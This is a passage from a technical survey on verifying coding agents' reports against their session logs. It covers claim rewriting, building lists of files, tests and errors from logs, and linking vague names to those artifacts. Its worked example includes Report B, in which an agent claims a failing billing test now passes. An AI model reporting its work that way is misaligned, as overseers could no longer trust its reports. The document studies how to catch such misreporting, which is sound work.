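Claimify produced desirable results slightly more often than three other extraction methods, at 80.6% against 78.2% to 78.4%. With Bing as the search engine, it again led slightly, at 80.5% against 78.6% to 79.3%, but its lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant. The two verdicts disagreed (results 5 and 6) for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 11.9% to 13.0% of the others', so for every method, adding the context changed the verdict on roughly one claim in eight. Some of those disagreements come more from the search than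 from the wording. In result 6, any evidence for *C_max* would also have supported *C*, but the search for *C* didn't find it.

The test is simpler when the checker reads the whole log for both versions, because the evidence is then the same. Results 3 and 4 cannot occur, because the same evidence would have to both support *C_max* and fail to support it. Result 6 cannot occur either, because *C_max* implies *C*, so evidence that supports *C_max* also supports *C*. The only undesirable result left is 5, where the evidence supports the vague claim *C* but not the full claim *C_max*. This happens at the end of Report B, because some test passes in the log but `test_invoice` does not.

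If the checker reads a vague claim as loosely as its words allow, missing context can lead to false credit but not to false penalties. The checker gives false penalties when it assumes the claim refers to one particular artifact and picks the wrong one. If the log is so long that the checker has to search it for each claim, all seven results are possible again.

### When rewriting improves verdicts

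The evidence on whether rewriting claims makes verdicts more accurate looks contradictory. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested rewriting on a benchmark in which every claim comes with the document to check it against. GPT-4 rewrote claims in the seven datasets where sentences depend on context, changing 11% to 57% of the claims in each. GPT-4's average accuracy as a checker did not change, while that of seven smaller checkers stayed the same or fell by up to 1.4 points. The cost of checking the benchmark with GPT-4 rose from $107 to $161.

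A newer comparison also favors leaving claims unchanged. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) tested several methods that break claims into self-contained parts before checking them against supplied evidence. With a large Qwen3.5 model as the checker, the best of these methods had an F1 score of 85.9, compared with 86.2 for checking the original claims directly. With a smaller Qwen3.5 model the gap was wider, 83.5 against 87.6. Much of the loss came from wrongly rejected claims, because a claim failed if the checker rejected any one of its parts.

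*MiniCheck* explains that a checker can often guess what a phrase refers to, especially when the claim and the document share a subject. If a document is about one person, "she" is unlikely to mean anyone else. A checker could not rely on this with the biographies that Gunjal and Durrett used, because the evidence included documents about several people with the same name. Rewriting those claims raised accuracy by between 4.7 and 7.5 points.

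Logs are more like those biographies than like the *MiniCheck* documents. The example session has two config files, two tests that the agent ran separately, and runs of the same test with opposite results. A log and its report always share a subject, so the subject doesn't help the checker choose among similar entries. Rewriting should matter most when a phrase could refer to several similar things, and very little when a claim already names a unique file. No study has yet tested this on agent logs.

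In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) split model-written biographies into short claims, rewrote each claim to stand alone, and had a small language model check both versions against Wikipedia. The verdict changed for about 19% of the claims. In about 16% it went from false to true, and nearly half of those rewrites had replaced a pronoun. Many of the original claims had probably failed only because "he" or "she" did not identify the person. Wanner and colleagues did not compare the changed verdicts with human labels, so their figures measure how sensitive the checker was to wording, not how much its accuracy improved.

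Rewriting may be more useful for finding evidence than for judging it. In *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024) generate a question about each potentially unclear noun, name, pronoun and verb in a sentence, then rewrite the sentence using answers drawn from the whole document. They leave a sentence unchanged if their model marks it as one it cannot rewrite. The rewritten claims improved the precision of evidence retrieval by a modest 1.08 points on average. Searching the whole document would help with a long report, where "the earlier error" may refer to something many paragraphs back.

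### Limiting the damage from a bad addition

A rewriter sometimes adds a false detail, which should not decide the checker's verdict on the original claim. Wanner and colleagues therefore give the checker both versions and instruct it to judge the original, using the rewrite only as context. One of their claims, "He began his wrestling career", was about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The rewrite correctly named Guerrera but added another wrestler's name as an alias. The checker judged the rewrite false on its own, but judged the claim true when given both versions.

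Using the rewrite as context protects the original claim when the rewrite identifies the right referent but gets a detail about it wrong. It protects the claim less when the rewrite identifies the wrong referent. If the original is "I fixed the config" and the rewrite mistakenly names `config/app.yaml`, a checker that uses the rewrite as context will look for an edit to the wrong file.

The TriQua system separates a claim into a core statement of subject, relation and object, and any number of qualifiers. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the core is that France has a population of 64.5 million, and the two qualifiers are the year and the exclusion. A claim with *m* qualifiers counts as *m* + 1 units, so if only the year is wrong, this claim scores 2/3 instead of 0.

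On 157 human-labeled biographies, TriQua's scores with the large Qwen3.5 model differed from the human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore. When Liu and colleagues scored each of TriQua's claims as a whole, the difference rose to 0.092. On a harder set of texts, a judge model rated 98.5% of TriQua's claims as supported by the source, compared with 97.0% of VeriScore's, but it rated more of VeriScore's claims as standing alone (98.0% against 95.4%). Liu and colleagues observed that VeriScore sometimes adds information that the source doesn't contain, the same conflict that Gunjal and Durrett described.

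Partial credit suits some claims in agent reports better than others. If an agent gets a line number wrong, most of its claim is still useful. But "The billing test passes after the timeout change" is useful only if the words "after the timeout change" are correct. If the test passed only before the change, the claim would earn half credit even though it completely misleads the user.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, try to prevent bad additions through training. For each sentence, their 8-billion-parameter model finds the verifiable content, rewrites it to stand alone, identifies relationships such as cause and time, and splits the result into claims. If the surrounding text doesn't settle a reference, the model can return "Cannot be decontextualized". The relationship step would help with Report A, where "because"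 links the failing test to the port. A checker that split that sentence too finely would never test the link.

The model first learned from examples written by a much larger model and was then trained with reinforcement learning. One part of the reward measured how closely a separate checker's verdicts matched the correct labels. Another part came from a judge model using a checklist, whose requirements included naming entities explicitly and adding nothing the text didn't support. A third part rewarded correct formatting.

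The trained model's macro-F1 score (the mean of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) averaged 71.75 over six test settings. VeriScore's prompt scored 69.76 with the same base model, and Magomere and colleagues' own prompt scored 69.17 without training. A 405-billion-parameter model using their prompt scored 71.07. These scores cover splitting and rewriting together, so they don't isolate the benefit of rewriting.

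Rewarding only the checker's verdicts and the format worked less well. This version raised the score from 67.46 to 72.71 on biographies, the kind of text used in training. On answers to general-knowledge questions, it lowered the score from 68.57 to 64.94, and the model produced fewer and broader claims. The full training method scored 67.23 on those answers, also slightly below the untrained model. A rewriter can evidently learn what suits one checker on one kind of text, so any rewriter for agent reports is worth testing on sessions unlike those it trained on.

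### Reports A and B rewritten

Rewriting an agent report works best in two passes. The rewriter first uses only the report to replace "that test" with "the auth test" or "the billing test", then adds paths and log entries in brackets. This order keeps the rewriter from taking the reference at the end of Report B to mean `test_login` just because `test_login` passed.

| Report | Rewritten claim | Verdict |
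|---|---|---|
| A | The auth test [`tests/test_auth.py::test_login`, L2] was failing because the config [`config/test.yaml`] had the wrong port. | supported |
| A | The agent fixed the config [`config/test.yaml`, L3]. | supported |
| A | The auth test [`tests/test_auth.py::test_login`] now passes [after L3]. | supported by L4 |
| B | The billing test [`tests/test_billing.py::test_invoice`, L5] was timing out. | supported |
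| B | The agent raised the [billing] client's timeout [`billing/client.py`, L6] because the billing test was timing out. | supported |
| B | The billing test [`tests/test_billing.py::test_invoice`] now passes [after L6]. | contradicted by L7 |

Claimify uses brackets for words that the question or the surrounding text implies. Most of the brackets here link a claim to the log, and these links are even less certain. In the two claims with "now", the bracket identifies the edit that the claim follows, but the checker chooses the test run, because a rewriter could choose one that makes the claim true.

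A rewrite can make a true claim false by inserting the wrong path. Suppose an agent reads `config/app.yaml`, fixes a different config file, and reports "I fixed the config". If the rewriter changes this to "The agent fixed `config/app.yaml`", the path looks like the agent's own words. If the rewrite is instead "The agent fixed the config [`config/app.yaml`]", the brackets show the checker that the path was inferred, so it can try the other config file before penalizing the agent.

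A rewrite can also fail by adding a detail that the agent never asserted. Report A attributes the failure to "the wrong port" without saying why the port was wrong. A rewriter that sees that the agent read `config/app.yaml` at L1 might write, "The auth test was failing because the port in `config/test.yaml` did not match the port in `config/app.yaml`." Both paths are real and the explanation is plausible, but if `config/app.yaml` sets no port, the claim is false and the agent is penalized for it.

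Adding true details to a claim can also distort the result, by crediting the agent for details it didn't report. A rewriter could expand "I raised the client's timeout" to "The agent raised the billing client's timeout from 5 to 30 seconds", copying the numbers from L6. If the checker then splits this into one claim about the change and one about the numbers, the second is certain to be supported, because the numbers came from the log. Wanner and colleagues warn that rewriting before splitting can inflate scores in a similar way, by repeating the same context in several claims.

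The effect on a reward can be large. Under the formula F/(T+1), Report B earns 2/4 = 0.50 for two supported claims out of three. With the copied numbers counted as a fourth claim, it earns 3/5 = 0.60, although the agent wrote nothing more and the agent's statement about the test is still false. A checker can prevent this by splitting the report into claims before adding anything from the log, and by using bracketed text only to find evidence, not as a claim.

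## Building the list of artifacts a phrase could mean

To fill in the bracketed paths and log entries in the rewritten claims above, a checker needs a list of everything in the session that a phrase could refer to. If the right artifact is missing from the list, the checker can only choose a wrong one or none. This happens often. *You Know What I Mean* (Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg, 2026) had models search GitHub for items mentioned indirectly in developer chats, and 70–92% of the stronger models' failures came before the search had found the right item.

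### From log entries to candidates

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, separate the objects in an agent's session, such as documents and tool outputs, from the events, such as tool calls. A candidate list needs both, because "the config" refers to a file and "the last run" refers to an event. To build the list, the checker:

1. pairs each tool call with its result;
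2. splits shell lines into separate commands;
3. extracts paths, test names, errors and commit hashes from the commands and their outputs;
4. gives each artifact an identifier that stays the same when its name changes;
5. records the artifact's other names (its aliases) and every log entry that read, changed or ran it.

The pairing should use the shared identifiers described earlier, not log order. The scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) lets the agent issue several read-only calls in parallel, and their results may return in a different order.

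Shell lines are harder to process. An agent could do most of the billing work from the example session in one call:

`cd billing && sed -i 's/5/30/' client.py; pytest -q ../tests/test_billing.py | tail -3`

This line changes directory, edits a file, runs a test file and shows the last three lines of the output. The name `client.py` refers to `billing/client.py` only because of the `cd` before it. By default, the line's exit code is that of `tail`, so it indicates success even if a test failed. A checker that treats the line as one command will probably miss either the edit or the test run.

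Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, split such lines into their parts. They also note that `cat` and `echo`, which normally display text, write to a file when a `>` follows. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) classifies a command by its observed effect on the repository as well as by its name, which helps in cases like these.

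The checker also has to account for how the scaffold runs commands. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), every shell call starts a new session, so a `cd` in one call has no effect on the next. If a scaffold keeps the same shell open, the checker must apply each `cd` to the calls that follow it.

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, wrote a rule-based parser for this kind of log and ran it on 143,209 sessions. They compared its labels for 500 actions with labels that at least five of six language models agreed on. The parser's labels matched on the main operation (such as reading, editing or testing) in 82.4% of cases, on whether the target was a test file in 77.0%, and on whether an edit created, changed or deleted a file in 68.8%. The sample deliberately included many unusual commands,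 so the parser may do better on ordinary ones. But the six models could make the same mistake, and no person checked the labels.

How hard it is to list the files an agent edited depends heavily on how the agent edits them. An editing tool receives the path as a separate argument, but a script may contain the path anywhere in its code or compute it while running. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data, Claude Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool when it ran in Claude Code, but only 37.0% in a scaffold built around the shell. In the shell-based scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol made 72.1% of its edits through short Python scripts.

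### What LEDGER parses and what it infers

LEDGER, the auditing tool by Kim and colleagues, carries out most of these steps on sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At fixed points, such as before and after a tool call, the scaffold triggers a small program that saves the call's details and copies the session transcript unchanged. A parser then sorts the transcript into Trace Records and records a gap wherever a line is missing or unfamiliar.

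The table applies LEDGER's layers to the port fix at L3 and the rerun at L4, and shows which of the layers a language model builds.

| Part of the graph | Built by | Content for L3 and L4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace Records | fixed parser | two calls and two results |
| Evidence Nodes | model | one node for each call with its result, and an artifact node for `config/test.yaml` |
| Edges | model | L3 "produces" the changed file; the change is "checked_by" L4 |
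| Workflow Nodes | model | an "execute" phase with L3 and a "validate" phase with L4 |

The model infers LEDGER's artifact nodes, the closest thing in LEDGER to a candidate list, by reading the path and the type of interaction from the text of the command, its arguments and its output. Kim and colleagues warn that the model's inferences can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They recommend replacing them with structured tool records where possible, and rebuilding the graph several times to check whether it stays the same.

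The LEDGER paper demonstrates the system in two case studies but does not measure its accuracy. In one, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, and its tests passed. The agent then noticed a problem with missing nodes, fixed it, and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned one passing run, although the log had two that tested different behavior. Listing both runs as candidates would at least show the checker that the message could refer to either.

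A checker can extract candidates with fixed rules where possible and use a model only for the rest. It should also record which method produced each candidate. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping this information, which they call provenance origin, for every relation in a session's record.

### When two names mean the same file

A single file can appear in a log as `client.py`, `./billing/client.py` and `/workspace/billing/client.py`. The agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* has an editing tool that requires absolute paths, but its shell also accepts relative ones, so both forms can occur in one session. The checker should convert every path to an absolute one, using the working directory at that point in the log, and keep the original forms as aliases.

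Several files can share an alias. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) includes an audit of 6,172 path-like references, of which 2,003 matched no tracked file in the repository. Excluding 192 that were unlikely to be repository paths, 62% of the unmatched references were file names with no directory. A checker should list every file with that name, because keeping only the first match would hide the ambiguity.

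Symbolic links can make one file look like two. If `config/current.yaml` is a link to `config/test.yaml`, a program that opens either path gets the same file. A checker that lists them as separate files may find no edit to the path the agent named. It should treat the link's path as an alias of the target, but keep the link itself as a separate candidate for claims such as "I pointed `current.yaml` at the test settings."

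After a rename, the artifact keeps its identifier and gains a new path. The checker can follow an explicit `git mv`, but if the agent creates a new file and deletes the old one, the checker has to compare their contents. The file system's own identifier, the inode number, stays the same after a simple rename but can change after an edit, because commands such as `sed -i` write a new file and move it into the old one's place.

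Functions are harder to follow than files because they can also split or merge. *We Must Have Missed This Comment* (2026) describes ReCite, a tool that traces function names in Linux kernel comments to functions that developers later removed or restructured. ReCite found the function for 999 of 1,081 mentions and reconstructed its later history for 869 of those 999.

Temporary copies need their own entries. Suppose an agent copies `config/test.yaml` to `/tmp/test.yaml`, corrects the port in the copy, runs a test that passes with it, and reports "I fixed the config." If the agent never copied the file back, the project's config still has the wrong port. A checker that merges the two files because they have the same name and nearly the same contents will wrongly credit the agent with fixing the project's config.

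The list also depends on when the checker looks. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) looks up names from code review comments in the repository as it was before the contributor's changes. Doing the same for an agent's session would miss every file the agent created, and looking only at the final state would miss every file it deleted. The checker should start with the initial files and apply each change in the log.

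Commits are easier because each has a unique hash. The checker only has to match shortened hashes to full ones and account for amended commits, which get new hashes.

### Commands, runs and tests

Liu, Chen and colleagues keep runs such as L2 and L4 apart by representing each session as a graph with one node per distinct command. Each node stores every step at which the agent ran that command, with its outcome and output. A candidate list can be organized the same way, so that "the test command" refers to the node and "the first run" refers to one step stored in it.

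Repeated commands are common. In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) merged repeated actions in the graphs of 3,973 sessions from eight combinations of agent and model. This made the graphs smaller by 9.6% to 28.2% on average, depending on the combination.

The checker needs an entry for each test, separate from the entries for commands and runs, with the test's result in each run. For example, `test_login` ran under its own name at L2 and L4, and presumably again at L5 as part of the whole suite.

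The output may not contain enough information to fill in those results. With `-q`, the Python test runner pytest prints a dot for each passing test, without its name. Badertdinov and Golubev found this option in 99.8% of Claude Opus 5's test commands in the shell-based scaffold. At L5, the log shows 41 passes and names only the failure. The checker can infer that `test_login` passed, but only if the suite included it and didn't skip it.

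### One error or two

"The error" can refer to one occurrence or to a recurring type. Suppose the full message at L5 was "TimeoutError: no reply after 5 s" and the one at L7 was "TimeoutError: no reply after 30 s". These are two occurrences of one type. "The error came back" refers to the type, while "the error before I changed the client" refers to the occurrence at L5.

Log parsing, a technique from system monitoring, can group such messages. It separates the fixed words in a message, called the template, from the parts that vary, called the parameters. Both messages above have the template `TimeoutError: no reply after <*> s`, with the parameters 5 and 30.

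Drain, a widely used log parser from 2017, uses a message's word count and first few words to choose a branch of a tree. It then adds the message to a similar group on that branch or starts a new one. Newer parsers use language models to decide which words vary. *CelerLog* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses simple statistics for messages with many variants and GPT-5.2 for the rest. *MicLog* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small model five labeled examples from the same kind of log.

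In the table below, grouping accuracy is the share of messages that a parser put in exactly the right group. Parsing accuracy is the share whose template it identified correctly. The last two rows come from *TRAIL* (Hodaeian, Li and Chen, 2026) and cover only message types that occur fewer than five times. EFParser is another parser that uses a language model.

| Tested by | Parser | Messages | Grouping accuracy | Parsing accuracy |
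|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Drain | all | 84.3% | 48.1% |
| Shan and colleagues | CelerLog | all | 92.7% | 87.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | Drain | all | – | 45.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | MicLog | all | – | 97.6% |
| Hodaeian and colleagues | Drain | rare types | 98% | 21% |
| Hodaeian and colleagues | EFParser | rare types | 98% | 67% |

The review *LLM4Log* (2026) warns against comparing such figures across papers, because studies differ in their data, template definitions and settings. It also notes that frequent messages dominate the averages, which can hide failures on rare ones.

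The rare types matter most here because most errors in a single session occur only a few times. A checker mainly needs to know which messages belong together, and even Drain groups rare types well. Hodaeian and colleagues suggest that small groups may be easier to get right. All of these tests used logs from systems such as servers and supercomputers, so an agent's terminal output, which mixes many programs, could be harder.

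If the error comes from the project's own code, the checker may not need to guess the template. *LLM-SrcLog* (2025) describes a system that extracts templates from source code in advance and matches messages against them. *DeepParse* (2026) has a language model write patterns for the variable parts of messages, and an ordinary parser can then apply those patterns the same way every time.

The checker should keep the parameters after grouping. In Report A, the port number is essential because messages about ports 5433 and 5432 would have the same template but describe different problems.

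Matching messages do not prove that two errors have the same cause. Many errors come with a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when the program failed. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) shows two crash reports from the Eclipse programming tool with the same error, the same first call and 27 further calls in common, which developers had assigned to different issues. Another pair belonged to one issue even though one trace had an extra call in the middle. Requiring identical traces would separate this pair, and *GPTrace* (2025) explains that this method often splits one bug into many groups. A candidate list should therefore record each occurrence and its template, and leave the step that checks the claim to determine whether the errors share a cause.

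### The list for the example session

The third column below contains only words that the checker can take from names, edits and messages by fixed rules.

| ID | Artifact | Words that could refer to it | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | `config/app.yaml` | app, config | read at L1 |
| F2 | `config/test.yaml` | test, config | edited at L3 |
| F3 | `billing/client.py` | billing, client | edited at L6 |
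| F4 | `tests/test_auth.py` | auth, test | contains T1 |
| F5 | `tests/test_billing.py` | billing, test | contains T2 |
| T1 | `test_login` | login, auth, test | failed at L2, passed at L4, passed at L5 (inferred) |
| T2 | `test_invoice` | invoice, billing, test | failed at L5 and L7 |
| C1 | command for `test_login` | login, auth, test | run at L2 and L4 |
| C2 | command for the whole suite | tests, suite | run at L5 |
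| C3 | command for `test_invoice` | invoice, billing, test | run at L7 |
| D1 | change of port from 5433 to 5432 | port, config | made at L3 |
| D2 | change of timeout from 5 to 30 seconds | timeout, client | made at L6 |
| E1 | ConnectionError on port 5433 | connection, port, error | occurred at L2 |
| E2 | TimeoutError | timeout, error | occurred at L5 and L7 |

A run's label combines two identifiers, so C1/L2 is the failing run of `test_login` and C1/L4 is the passing one. Likewise, E2/L5 and E2/L7 are the two timeouts.

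Some words barely narrow the choice of artifacts in the list. "Config" fits two files and an edit. "Test" fits the config file F2 as well as the actual tests, so a program could wrongly resolve "the test config" to `tests/test_auth.py`. "Timeout" could mean the setting the agent changed or the error it was trying to fix.

Forty passing tests are missing from the list because their names don't appear in the log. The checker could get the names by using pytest to list the suite. It should also add files that the agent never touched, since a claim such as "I didn't change the deployment settings" refers to something that may not appear in the log.

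### What never reaches the list

Suppose the agent had also run `bash scripts/reset.sh`, which restored `config/local.yaml` to its defaults. The log would contain the script's name but not the config file's. If the agent then reported "I reset the local config", the checker would find only F1 and F2, see that neither was reset, and penalize a true claim.

The file fingerprints that Ghosh stores after each call would reveal the change to `config/local.yaml`, but not files that a script only reads. To find those, the checker needs a record from the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that monitors an agent's system calls, the requests a program makes to open files or start other programs. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also label each file that an agent's process writes with the model exchange that led to it. Their tool made three test tasks take between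 4.5% and 8.0% longer. They have not yet measured how often the labels are missing or wrong.

Truncation also removes candidates. The file viewer in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* cuts off files after 10,000 characters, and agents often shorten test output with commands such as `tail`.

If the output at L5 had been cut to its last line, "1 failed, 41 passed", the list would contain no `test_invoice` failure and no TimeoutError before L7. In Report B, the agent explains that the billing test was timing out, "so I raised the client's timeout". The only timeout on record would then come after the edit at L6, and a checker could wrongly conclude that the agent had invented its reason.

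The checker can guard against this by marking L5 as truncated and noting that the script call may have touched other files. Then, if a phrase matches nothing on the list, or its only match comes too late, the missing artifact may be in the truncated part of L5 or among the files the script touched.

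## Linking names to files, functions and tests

A checker can link a full path such as `config/test.yaml` by looking it up in a list of candidates. But reports often give only part of a name, as in "the config", "`client.py`" or "the auth test". The checker then has to work out the rest from the surrounding words and the log.

### From a phrase to a link

Entity linking usually takes four steps:

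1. Detect the phrases that might name an artifact.
2. Generate candidates for each phrase, such as every listed artifact that shares a word with it.
3. Score each candidate.
4. Accept the best candidate if its score is above a threshold, and otherwise answer "none".

The checker should detect any phrase that might refer to a file, function or test, because it can still resolve a mistaken detection to "none" but can't link a phrase it missed. For example, in "The client asked for a longer timeout", "the client" means a customer, not `billing/client.py`, so it should resolve to "none".

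A simple way to score a candidate *c* for a phrase *p* is a weighted sum:

S(p, c) = w₁N + w₂T + w₃C + w₄A

- *N* (name similarity) is the share of the phrase's words that are among the candidate's listed words.
- *T* (type match) is 1 if the candidate is the kind of thing the phrase calls for, and 0 if not.
- *C* (context similarity) is the share of the sentence's other artifact words that appear in the candidate's path or contents.
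- *A* (activity) is 1 if the agent edited, ran or made the candidate, 0.5 if the agent only read it, and 0 otherwise.

In Report A, both mentions of "the config" refer to the same thing, so the checker can take the context from the more informative sentence, "The auth test was failing because the config had the wrong port." The other artifact words in that sentence are "auth", "test" and "port". Three artifacts on the list have the word "config". The scores below use made-up weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and assume that `config/app.yaml` doesn't set a port.

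| Candidate | N | T | C | A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `config/test.yaml` | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| `config/app.yaml` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| the port change at L3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the checker links the phrase to `config/test.yaml`. The two files can't be distinguished by name similarity. `config/test.yaml` scores higher mostly because of context, since its path contains "test" and it contains a port setting.

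The activity term can make the check circular. "I fixed the config" asserts that the agent edited a config, so a score that rewards editing favors whichever file makes the claim true. The link in this example doesn't depend on that term, since the two files score 0.80 and 0.60 without it. But if the edited file had been `config/db.yaml`, and `config/app.yaml` also set a port, both files would score 0.70 without the activity term, and the edit alone would decide the link. Counting reading and editing equally is safer when a claim is about an edit.

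The threshold matters when the right artifact isn't on the list. If the agent reported "I updated the deploy config", the best candidate would again be `config/test.yaml`, but it would match only half of the phrase's words and nothing else in the sentence. Its score would be 0.15 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.55, which is below the threshold, so the checker would return "none".

### Earlier tools for names in documentation and forums

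Software engineers faced this problem long before coding agents existed, because people who write about code rarely give full names. *Recovering Traceability Links between an API and Its Learning Resources* (Dagenais and Robillard, 2012) describes RecoDoc, a tool that links names in a Java library's documentation and support messages to the library's API. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions and other code elements that a library offers to other programs. In Java, functions are called methods and belong to classes. One user guide mentions `year()`, a method that 11 of the library's classes define. A reader can tell that this is the `DateTime` method because the section starts by mentioning that class.

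RecoDoc collects every method with the right name and passes the candidates through a series of filters. It first discards names that probably belong to other software, then methods whose parameters don't match. It then looks for a mention of a class that has the method, first in the same expression, then in the same section or message, and finally in the whole page or thread. Once it finds one, it ignores classes mentioned further away. If several candidates remain, RecoDoc links the name to the highest-ranked one only if this search found a suitable class. Otherwise it leaves the name unlinked.

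RecoDoc's filtering reduced the average number of candidates per name, for methods and similar elements, from 16.8 to 0.7. In 86% of cases, the context that decided the link was in the same expression, section or message. Of the 123 false links, 98 came from words like "session" that a writer had used for a general concept but that also named a class. "Client" and "config" could cause the same error in agent reports.

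The nearest-first search suits agent reports. If an agent writes "In the billing code, I raised the timeout in `client.py`", the word "billing" in the same sentence points to `billing/client.py`, even if the previous paragraph was about another package.

*Live API Documentation* (Subramanian, Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) describes Baker, a tool that identifies the API names in short code examples, mostly from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Baker looks up each name in a large database of APIs and uses the rest of the code to narrow the candidates. One example calls several methods on a class named `History`, a name shared by 58 classes in the database. Only four of them have a suitable `addHistoryListener` method, and only two of those also have `getToken`. Later calls leave one class, which Baker applies to every mention on a second pass. Identifying the class also determines which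 `getToken` the code calls and its return type, which can help identify other names.

Baker's approach works because code examples normally call methods that exist, but an agent's claim may be false. Suppose a repository contains `billing/utils.py` and `auth/utils.py`, and only the auth file has a function called `retry()`. The agent tries to add `retry()` to the billing file, fails, and reports "I added `retry()` to `utils.py`." A checker that uses Baker's approach will choose `auth/utils.py` because that file contains `retry()`. If it then inspects only the final files, it will accept the false claim. A checker should therefore narrow the candidates using what the agent takes for granted in making a claim, not what the agent asserts.

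*Resolving API Mentions in Informal Documents* (Uddin and Robillard, 2017) presents ANACE, which links names in forum posts to whole Java libraries. These names can be ambiguous: "Jackson" may refer to one of several libraries or to a person, and "spring" may be a library or a season. For each candidate library, a naive Bayes classifier (a simple statistical model trained on labeled examples) calculates a confidence between 0 and 1 from the similarity of the names, the surrounding text and the nearby code, and from the library's popularity. ANACE keeps candidates with a confidence above 0.5. If there are none, it treats the word as a false match.

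When several candidates pass, ANACE uses the dependencies between libraries to choose among them. It doesn't rely on confidence alone, because related libraries can have similar features and incomplete descriptions. For example, it links "Jackson" in "In apache-camel, Jackson can deserialize JSON" to the Apache Camel library, which has its own Jackson module. A checker could use the relation between a test and the config file it loads in the same way. If `test_login` loads `config/test.yaml`, that is good evidence about what "the config" means in Report A, whether or not the agent fixed the file.

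Forum posts often mark code with special formatting, which makes names easier to find. In *ARCLIN*, Huo, Su and colleagues (2022) removed that formatting and linked names in plain sentences to the APIs of five Python libraries. A neural network first decides which words are API names. To train it without human labels, they automatically labeled words that matched a full API name or contained a dot or parentheses. They then shortened some of those names to their last part, so the network had to learn from context.

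For each name, ARCLIN considers APIs whose last part starts with the same two letters. Another model predicts from the whole sentence which library it is about. ARCLIN then adds two similarity scores, each with a maximum of 1, and accepts the best candidate if the total reaches 1.1. One score compares the meanings of the words, using numerical representations learned from text, and the other counts exact matches. Both give rare words more weight, based on their inverse document frequency:

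IDF(w) = log(number of documents / (number of documents containing w + 1))

The same weighting would help with the example session. Of the 14 artifacts on the list, seven have "test" and three have "config". Treating each artifact as a document gives "test" a weight of 0.56 and "config" a weight of 1.25. For the phrase "the test config", the weighted name similarity is 1 for `config/test.yaml`, 0.69 for `config/app.yaml` and 0.31 for `tests/test_auth.py`. Without the weights, the last two would tie at 0.5.

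Huo and colleagues also measured what each part of ARCLIN contributed. Without the network that detects names, precision fell from 0.784 to 0.112, because ordinary words such as "where" matched functions such as `numpy.where()`. Without the library predictor, F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.680.

| Tool | Test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecoDoc | documentation and messages for four Java libraries | 96% | 96% |
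| Baker | Java code examples | 98% | 83% |
| Baker | JavaScript code examples | 97% | 96% |
| ANACE | no results reported | – | – |
| ARCLIN | plain sentences about five Python libraries | 78% | 74% |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the inputs differ in difficulty. Baker's figures count only names that it narrowed to a single candidate, which it did for 69% of names outside Java's standard library. In an informal analysis of the rest, Subramanian and colleagues found that more than half of the ties arose because projects had copied source files from other projects. An agent that makes temporary copies of files would cause the same kind of tie.

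ARCLIN's input most resembles the prose of an agent report, and its accuracy was the lowest. Searching for exact full names would have found only 7% of the API names in its test sentences.

### Language models that find names

More recent systems use language models to find names but still rely on fixed rules for at least part of the linking. They build on TransArC, a rule-based system for documents about a program's architecture, which Keim, Corallo and colleagues presented in *Recovering Trace Links Between Software Documentation And Code* (2024). Such documents may use different names from the code, such as "persistence component" for code in a folder called `dataaccess`.

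TransArC bridges this gap with an architecture model, a description of the program's components and how they connect. It links the documentation to the components and the components to the code, then joins the two sets of links. It compares two names by measuring how much of one the other makes up. "Database" makes up half of "DatabaseAdapter", for example, so the score is 50%. Its average F1 over five open-source projects was 0.82.

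When several of TransArC's rules score the same pair, it usually keeps the highest score instead of adding them. One strong clue is then enough for a high score, and weak clues don't lower it. But when a name matches perfectly, other evidence can't change the score. For "the config" in Report A, both config files would score 1.

TransArC needs an architecture model, which many projects don't have. In *Who's Who?*, Fuchss, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a list of component names from a language model. Their system, ExArch, prompts the language model to discuss the documentation and then list the components. ExArch then uses TransArC's rules to make the links.

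ExArch with GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.87 using a hand-made architecture model. These averages weight each project by its number of links, and two of the five projects contain almost 90% of the links. When every project counts equally, the scores are 0.76 and 0.82, a wider gap.

Fuchss and colleagues attribute a drop in precision from 0.81 to 0.49 on one project to a single difference in component names. CodeLlama and GPT-4o produced similar lists of components, but CodeLlama's included "PersistenceTier" where GPT-4o's had "DataStorage". The rules match names, so their accuracy depends on the names they receive. A checker can reduce this risk by taking names from the log and the repository instead of asking a model to invent them.

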